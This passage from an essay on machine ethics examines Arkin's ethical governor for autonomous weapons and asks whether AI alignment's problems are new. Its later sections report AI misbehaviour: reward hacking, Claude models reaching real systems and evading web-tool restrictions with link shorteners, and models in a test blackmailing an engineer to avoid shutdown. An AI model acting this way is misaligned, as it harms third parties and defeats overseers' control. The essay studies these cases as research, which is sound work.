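Arkin's team acknowledged that their research rests on the major assumption that robots will be able to identify targets accurately and report how certain each identification is. Arkin and colleagues later wrote that this was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They still expected robots to outperform humans eventually, thanks to better sensors, faster processing and information from many viewpoints at once.

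The computer scientist Noel Sharkey thinks this assumption leaves out most of the problem. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he calls the governor a "back-end system" that relies on information from other systems that nobody has built yet. He illustrates the limits of machine identification with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radar and dives into it. The Harpy can check a radar signal against a database, but it cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

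Identifying people is harder still, because fighters in many recent wars have not worn uniforms. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the hypothetical example of a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand what was happening, but a robot might see one person running towards it and two others with weapons. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the governor to illustrate the same difficulty, since someone or something has to classify the situation before any coded rule can apply.

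This objection is partly out of date. In 2012 Sharkey expected that machines might manage limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within fifty years. AI systems can already describe what people in a video are doing, and one might well recognise the children's game. Doing this reliably in combat, with an enemy trying to mislead the machine, is much harder. In *The Future of War* (2019), Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis largely agree with Arkin and would allow only ethically programmed machines to fight wars, but they too call unreliable identification the most significant obstacle.

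There is little public evidence about how well military systems perform now. According to a Carnegie Endowment interview about the Pentagon's AI programme, US forces used AI in 2026 to strike targets in Iran faster than before, but the government would not explain what its main systems do or whether they work.

### Turning the law into rules

Even with perfect sensors, a robot would need a definition of a civilian. Sharkey points out that the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense here, and that a 1977 addition to the conventions defines a civilian only as somebody who is not a combatant. The governor reduces this question to a single assertion that the robot has identified its target, and does not examine how the perception system reached that conclusion.

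A robot could also obey the law without behaving well. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a child who points a gun at a robot. Shooting the child might be lawful, but a human soldier might think of his own children and look for a way to avoid shooting. Arkin and colleagues reply that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion, including for civilians and the wounded, so a robot that obeys them strictly shows compassion.

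This reply does not cover the child, since the example assumes that the law permits the shot. The governor may even make such cases worse. A soldier who is allowed to shoot can usually choose not to. The governor allows a shot only when a rule of engagement requires it, which prevents killings that nobody ordered. But once a rule requires a shot and the other checks are satisfied, the robot cannot spare the target unless a human steps in.

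In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) argues that the comparison with Watt's governor hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine gains nothing if it runs out of control, but the people who design or operate a war robot may want it to do things that a strict governor would forbid. He also objects that the design leaves no place for conscience and dissent, and that engineers would settle battlefield ethics out of public view.

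Arkin had partly anticipated the worry about operators. Arkin and colleagues say that a robot should refuse an unlawful order, and they make it much easier to stop the robot from firing than to make it fire:

- **To stop an attack** that the governor has permitted, one operator can cancel it at once.
- **To force an attack** that the governor has blocked, two people must enter codes, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off each rule that the attack would break. The system then reports the override to higher authorities.

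They add that it may be wise to leave out the option to force an attack. These measures would restrain a reckless officer but not an army that wanted looser rules, because the army chooses who holds the keys and who writes the constraints.

### Weighing deaths against military advantage

The laws of war prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sharkey divides applying this rule into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, and he notes that the US military already had software for this called "bugsplat". In his example, such software might reduce the number of children killed at a school from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all.

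The governor's search deals with the easy problem, while people answer the hard one in advance by filling in the table and rating the mission. That is better than leaving it to the machine, but they must answer without knowing the circumstances. In another example from Human Rights Watch, an aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city. Traffic keeps moving, a school bus may appear, and the leader's military importance may change during the war. Human Rights Watch says such judgments "cannot be boiled down to a simple algorithm".

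Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, answers with "bounded morality": a robot used only in narrow, well-understood situations would not need all of a person's moral abilities. He would limit these robots to such situations, alongside human soldiers, and use them more in wars between states than against insurgents. This limit is reasonable, but a convoy next to a hospital and a taxi already seems hard to fit within it.

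The programmers needed table entries for every combination of necessity and damage, and the law did not supply them. Lawyers already knew about this gap, so the table is weaker evidence for the precision version of the novelty claim than it looks. According to Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross's official commentary says that the test allows a "fairly broad margin of judgment", and courts ask what a reasonable commander would have expected. The law may be vague here on purpose, since a fixed number of acceptable deaths would be wrong in many cases. Arkin's team showed where a programmer would have to put the numbers, but did not claim to have found the right ones.

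### Who answers for a mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that somebody must be responsible for any war crime, but that nobody can fairly be held responsible for one committed by a fully autonomous robot. The commander did not choose the target, and Human Rights Watch adds that the programmer could not foresee every decision and that victims of war could not realistically sue a manufacturer in a foreign country.

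Arkin's answer is the responsibility advisor, a program the operator must go through before a mission. It checks the operator's identity and training, then displays, one at a time, the mission's obligations to fire, with real cases that illustrate the ethical issues. The operator has to accept each obligation, review any prohibitions that have changed since training, and finally type their name to take responsibility.

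In a small trial, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user and planned two missions, the funeral and another based on video footage of a US helicopter crew who shot three insurgents and were then told to kill the one who was only wounded. The program displayed the relevant rules both times. The team had not yet tested whether reading the rules changes what operators do, but planned to.

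The procedure shows who accepted responsibility, but not whether blaming them is fair. If the robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the operator who typed their name could not have predicted the error and may have had no chance to prevent it. Arkin and colleagues concede that it would be naive to think the advisor solves every such problem, and point out that responsibility for war crimes committed by humans is often hard to establish too.

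Arkin's team also responded to an earlier argument by Matthias that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns, because its operator can no longer predict what it will do. They kept neural networks and similar methods out of the ethical parts of the robot so that people could always read its rules. This supports the conditions version of the novelty claim, at least as it concerns training, because machine ethicists saw that learning machines raised a further question about responsibility, and Arkin's team chose to avoid it. But Matthias, a philosopher outside the alignment community, had already raised that question in 2004 about learning machines of all kinds.

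### Guilt as a number

Arkin's later work added moral emotions, beginning with guilt. After each attack, the ethical adaptor compares the damage the robot caused with the damage the governor predicted. If the damage was significantly worse than predicted, or if a human criticises the robot's conduct, a variable called guilt goes up. The basic formula is:

guilt added = a × (harm − threshold)

The harm figure combines casualties and property damage, using weights the designers choose. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more important missions, so the same accident produces less guilt on those missions.

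Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, beginning with the most destructive. At maximum guilt, it cannot fire, though it can still do jobs such as reconnaissance. In one simulation, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths. Its guilt rises when it learns that it has killed two civilians and badly damaged a nearby building. Arkin and his colleagues stress that the numbers are arbitrary and that the robot does not feel anything.

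Sharkey compares the variable to a thermostat, which turns off the heating when the temperature gets too high. He thinks "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name, because the word "guilt" encourages politicians and generals to believe that a robot understands what it has done. The convoy scenario supports his point. If the taxi's occupants died exactly as the governor had predicted, the robot's guilt variable would not rise unless somebody complained, whereas a human pilot might feel guilty about those deaths for years.

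The mechanism would still be a sensible precaution under a plainer name. When a robot's predictions have been wrong, its next one is less trustworthy, and taking away its largest bombs limits the damage it can do.

### Robots compared with soldiers

Arkin's most general reply to his critics is that they compare robots with an ideal soldier. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Those who reported high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

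Arkin argues that robots could do better than human soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of its target. It doesn't get angry or want revenge. It need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* may have done when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also report crimes by the soldiers around it. If robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, Arkin thinks there might even be a duty to use them.

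The survey shows that many soldiers behave badly, but a governor could prevent only some of the resulting deaths. A soldier who kills a prisoner in revenge knows whom he is killing, and a robot that followed its rules would not do it. But the robot could still mistake a civilian for a fighter and kill him without breaking any rule it was able to apply. To compare robots with soldiers, we would need to know how often each makes both kinds of error, and Arkin has figures only for the soldiers' misconduct.

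Human Rights Watch also argues that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. Troops may refuse to fire on their own people, but a dictator's robots would not refuse. A governor would not stop the robots from firing if the dictator wrote its rules.

Sparrow later accepted part of Arkin's argument. In *Robots and respect*, he says the case for letting machines choose targets in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. He still thinks the practice is wrong because it fails to show proper respect for the humanity of the enemy. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, though he says its strongest form depends on regarding the robot itself as the one that kills.

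Many people seem to share some of this unease. In Arkin's survey for the Army project, 56 per cent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, even though the typical respondent was a young man with a positive attitude to robots. Arkin has supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they meet international standards, and says that his research does not provide a "fieldable solution".

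### What armies have fielded

Weapons that choose their own targets have been in service for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several, including the Phalanx gun that defends ships, the Patriot air defence system and weapons like the Harpy. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

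These weapons can attack without a human approving each shot if certain conditions hold, which is different from checking each shot against a coded version of the laws of war. It is unclear whether any army had fielded such a check by 2026, and military secrecy makes it hard to find out. In a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA 2017), Arkin wrote that the whole field was still in the early stages of basic research and that battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away".

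The idea has influenced research more visibly. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces a line from the governor to robots that simulate the consequences of possible actions before choosing one, to mathematical methods for verifying such robots, and to recent systems that combine learned estimates of risk with explicit rules. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School used similar constraints to keep robot submarines out of forbidden areas during a search.

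Arkin's group adapted the governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can make a patient's face less expressive, which can strain the patient's relationship with their carer. The group programmed a small humanoid robot with rules from occupational therapy manuals, and the robot steps in when the relationship starts to deteriorate.

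## What the early systems assumed, and whether alignment's questions begin there

The three teams each got a system working partly by taking things for granted. If the conditions version of the novelty claim is right, the new ethical questions should appear where the builders' assumptions fail. Five assumptions matter most:

| Assumption | Rensselaer's hospital robots | The Andersons' care robot | Arkin's governor |
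|---|---|---|---|
| The machine does what its code requires | a premise of the proof | the robot does whatever its principle prefers | true of the governor, but not of the controller it checks |
| Its inputs are correct and already carry moral labels | people classify each procedure as permitted, forbidden or obligatory | a doctor enters how much harm a missed dose would do | perception software labels the target |
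| It has few actions, all known in advance | two harmful actions, to do or not do | remind, wait or notify | fire or hold fire, with a choice of weapon and position |
| It cannot change its code or get round its overseers | overseers choose the code and the logic | the principle stays fixed once learned | two people must agree to change the stored laws of war |
| People can correct its mistakes | it stops and consults them | they can add cases and retrain it | an operator can cancel an attack |

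Bringsjord and colleagues considered only two actions in the Rensselaer example, to keep it simple. They expected a real hospital code to assign a moral category to every basic action the robots could take.

Correcting a mistake can mean changing the machine or undoing the harm. Arkin's operator can call off the next attack but cannot revive the people killed in the taxi. His design assumes only that people can still change or stop the machine, the ability that alignment writers fear losing.

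In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage argued that machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely but could not guarantee it, because ethics is unsettled, computers have limited power and the world is complicated. He added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. These limits apply to a pill-reminding robot as well as to a superintelligence, so they don't by themselves support the conditions version.

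One rough way to separate ethical problems from technical ones is to suppose that everybody already agreed on what the machine ought to do. Any problem that remained would be technical, and even if it were new and very serious, it would not make the ethics new.

### Machines that learn the wrong thing

The care robot takes the action its principle ranks highest because the Andersons programmed it to. A machine trained by reinforcement has no line of code that makes it pursue what its developers want; they reward some behaviour, and the machine develops whatever tendencies the reward produces.

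Reward hacking occurs when a machine earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The boat in CoastRunners did this when it circled for points. In their backflip project, Christiano and colleagues also trained a robot to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

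In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be accurate, but the machine learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game where the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

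Both failures clearly meet the test for technical problems, because nobody disagreed that the robot should hold the object or that the player should collect the coin.

They are nonetheless central to alignment. Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who calls generalisation the field's fundamental challenge. Pachocki writes that as machines become smarter, they work with higher-level concepts in settings less and less like those in training, and people find it hard to be sure how the machines will act.

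A defender of the conditions version could reply that values are less clear-cut than coins. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to be honest, and a user then asks it to bluff at poker. Somebody has to decide whether bluffing is dishonest before anyone can say whether the chatbot has generalised wrongly. That is an ethical question, but people asked it about poker players long before chatbots existed. The Andersons had the same difficulty on a small scale, when four training cases left two others undecided and their program supplied the answers.

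### Bad information and the people who supply it

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that even a perfect moral reasoner would not ensure that a robot behaves well, because it could reason correctly from wrong facts. He imagines a robot in a room with several towers of soda cans, whose only moral rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is away. The rule is so simple that if the robot knocks down the red tower, its moral reasoning cannot be to blame.

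Briggs then adds a dishonest operator, and the programmers improve the robot each time it fails:

- The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower. The operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. It does, because nobody has told it what going straight would do.
- The programmers add that fact. The operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot believes him.
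- They make it trust its sensors over its operator. He says that the owner has given him the red tower, and the robot knocks it down.
- They make it disbelieve everything an operator says after a forbidden order. He can no longer trick it, but neither can an honest user who mixed up two towers explain the mistake, because the robot has stopped listening.

More rules about consequences would help only up to a point. The tower might be hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. Briggs connects this with the frame problem, the difficulty of finding the consequences that matter without working through all the ones that don't. A military robot could be under attack while it was still checking the millions of ways its operator might be misusing it.

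Briggs suggests that the robot could ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises that going straight will destroy the tower, and still wants to do it. This would catch honest mistakes, but the answers come from the person whose honesty is in doubt, and he doesn't claim to have a full solution.

Briggs points out that Arkin's human override would deal with the paralysis, since people could tell the robot to stop deliberating and act. It would also return control to the people the robot had judged to be a risk, though Arkin's requirement that two people agree would make abuse harder.

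False information has since contributed to more serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. A rule against causing harm would permit an attack on a simulated company but not on a real one, so what the rule permits depends on whether the description is true. The false description does not necessarily excuse everything, since a capable model may find evidence that its targets are real.

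Agreement about ethics would not have corrected the robot's beliefs about the tower, or Claude's instructions. The remaining question is how suspicious a machine should be of the people it serves, which is partly ethical because suspicion burdens honest users. But Briggs himself cites research on doctors who face a similar question when they must judge whether a patient asking for painkillers is in pain or addicted. The question also arises for a robot that can do little more than push over cans, which counts against the conditions version.

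### Ways round a restriction

A machine may also reach its goal by means that its designers did not foresee and would have ruled out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives several examples. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, though some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

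A care robot with three possible actions cannot do anything like this. In principle, the Rensselaer robots could not either, because they would need a proof that the workaround was permissible. But their overseers would have to classify actions in advance, and a model that can write programs and use the web has too many possible actions for anyone to list. Its developers need a general standard instead, perhaps that it should respect restrictions other people have set.

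Part of the problem is ethical. Two developers could both think that a machine should follow rules and still disagree about whether a limit on a web tool is a rule or only a defect in the tool. An office worker faces the same question when her company's filter blocks a page she needs and she finds a copy elsewhere. Great capability makes such cases more frequent and harder to predict, but they arise without it, as one did with Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting softbot.

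### Machines that resist correction

A machine resists correction if it acts to stop people from changing its goals or switching it off. Current models have done this in experiments. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) uses a test in which a model learns from fictional emails that it is about to be decommissioned and that the man handling the shutdown is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

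In one example, the model reasoned that its main goal was to serve American interests and that it could no longer do so if it were decommissioned. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that a machine would protect its goals for much the same reason. The test makes this behaviour easier to produce because its designers gave the model a strong goal and an obvious way to defend it.

Even if everybody agreed that a machine should always let people switch it off, getting it to do so would still be a difficult technical problem. But should it always accept correction, even from people who are making it worse? Arkin wanted his robots to refuse unlawful orders, but if a robot let anyone with access rewrite its rules, a dictator could make it obey them.

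A machine can refuse an order without resisting correction, for example by declining to fire while leaving its off switch alone. Kutasov and colleagues used a similar standard when generating some of their training examples. They gave the model a temporary instruction describing an AI that opposes deception, openly objects to rules it finds unjust, and argues for changing them, but ultimately leaves the decision to humans. Of the instructions they tried, this one worked best.

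That is a position on conscientious objection, which philosophers have long debated. It is stricter than many people would be with human beings, since they might admire an official who secretly sabotaged an unjust policy. One reason to be stricter with machines is that nobody can yet reliably check their values, so a machine that resists because it is right may look just like one that resists because its training went wrong.

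This gives the conditions version some support. Nobody needs a theory of obedience for a robot that can only remind, wait or call, but its makers would need one if it could stop them from changing it. Still, the question of how far a subordinate should defer is old, and a machine's capability and the difficulty of checking its values together give people a new reason to answer it differently.

In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019), Stephen Cave and colleagues raise further risks, including that people could corrupt an ethical machine. Vanderelst and Winfield, who programmed a robot to follow Asimov's laws, had shown in related experiments how easily someone could modify an ethical robot to compete with people or behave aggressively. The fourth assumption therefore holds only if neither the machine nor anyone else rewrites its code.

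Another risk is that a machine might come to deserve moral consideration. Training it to accept its own shutdown would then need a justification that training a care robot does not. Whether such training is justified is an ethical question that depends on what the machine is like, so it fits the conditions version better than reward hacking does. But the question did not begin with the alignment community. Gips rejected Asimov's laws in 1991 because he thought they were laws for slaves, and people had asked what creators owe their creations long before that.

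Correction also depends on finding the mistakes. After the security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A set of transcripts that the search had missed contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A family can notice when a care robot calls the doctor too often, but nobody can read that many transcripts without help from another machine. Anthropic used Claude to review the ones that an initial scan had flagged. Finding mistakes on this scale is a technical problem of oversight, however serious it becomes.

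### Principles written in English

Much of the early work in both fields also assumed that a machine needs its ethics in an exact form. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote their ethical codes as formulas because machines could not yet work from English. They took inspiration from Gottfried Leibniz, who dreamed that philosophers in a dispute would one day sit down and say "Let us calculate." They also argued that ethicists work with explicit statements and logic, and never try to turn ethical concepts into something like a set of numbers. They wrote that they could not see how anyone would succeed without logic, but that this did not make it impossible.

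Language models have since provided another method. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a long document in English that it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and warns that Claude may not always live up to them. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the current approach, stresses that the constitution explains the reasons for those intentions.

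Claude's constitution consists mostly of broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, according to an analysis summarised in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It is therefore not a legal code for machines. "Drive carefully" is a standard, whereas a speed limit is a rule. Standards are deliberately vague, and the Andersons had ruled out vagueness. Anthropic says it favoured precision over accessibility in writing the document, but a precise explanation of a value is still far from a formula.

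Being able to give a machine principles in English does not mean that it will follow them. Kutasov and colleagues studied what makes the difference, mostly using two older Claude models. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Then they gave copies of the model different extra training and compared the results. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

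| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 22% |
| dilemmas much like the test, in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| the same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

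The second and third rows show the same good conduct in similar situations. The AI turns down the chance to misbehave in both rows, but in the third it is more likely to discuss its values and explain why.

The advice examples did as well with far less text, even though they resembled the test much less. In each example, a user can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI only gives advice. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution as closely as possible. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, barely better than with no extra training.

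Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, but this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. They think the original models had gaps in their safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In unfamiliar situations, in their view, the models relied on what they had learned from the internet, including science fiction, about how AIs behave.

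Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test had a further weakness, because it improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Bringsjord and colleagues had demanded proofs because they distrusted tests, but nobody has such a proof for Claude. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. They also say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to hack its rewards if its training encouraged this.

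Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging about alignment training as a whole. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside models, writes that such training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose methods carried over to unfamiliar tests better than the obvious one did but were not shown to carry over everywhere.

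Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which is a problem for Moor's proposal to judge a robot by its justifications. In 2006 it was reasonable to hope that the reasons a machine printed would be the ones it had used, as they are in a logical proof. Training on the ethical reasoning in Kutasov and colleagues' examples, which is the explanation the user sees, improved behaviour. But a model can give a good explanation that had little to do with its choice, so researchers now try to check its internal activity as well.

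### How this affects the precision version

The success of principles written in English weakens the argument that alignment's questions were new because programs could not run on vague rules, which would force builders to discover unanswered questions. A developer can now write that a care robot should respect a patient's refusal unless the harm is serious, and a language model will produce some answer in every case. The developer can also try leaving conflicts between duties to the model's judgment, which the Andersons could not do with their program.

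Allen and colleagues' test for a moral theory was whether a computer could carry it out. Some theories that once failed this test seem to have failed partly because the computers of the time were too limited, which is not evidence of a gap in moral philosophy.

The vague question still has to be answered. When the patient has gone four hours without her medicine, the robot must either call the doctor or not. If the model makes that choice, the result may vary from day to day, and its developers may never learn that there was a choice to make. The Andersons had to put a number in a table, where Hooker and Kim could find it and object. Training a model on broad standards makes it easier to build a machine that acts on a moral principle whose implications no one has worked out.

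Developers still need exact answers when they test the machine. To report that misbehaviour fell from 22 to 15 per cent, Kutasov and colleagues needed a way to decide which responses counted as misbehaviour. They had also tried selecting training examples with the model that normally predicts which answers raters will prefer. This worked even worse than their first method, they think because the model was bad at identifying proper behaviour in these dilemmas. A defender of the precision version could therefore look for new ethical questions in the design of tests. These tests did not need to raise any, because almost everyone condemns blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. A test built around the patient who refuses her medicine would be much harder to mark.

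Machine ethicists have also begun to work with trained machines. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes an agent that learns its task from rewards and learns its moral obligations separately, from feedback on particular cases. It must meet those obligations while carrying out the task. The design combines the learning that Arkin kept out of his governor with the case-by-case teaching that the Andersons used.

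Someone has to give the feedback, so the dispute over whose moral judgments a machine should learn from applies here too. The Andersons relied on ethicists, and Delphi's developers relied on the general public. For the advice examples in *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude itself had the final say on each reply, working from principles Anthropic had written.
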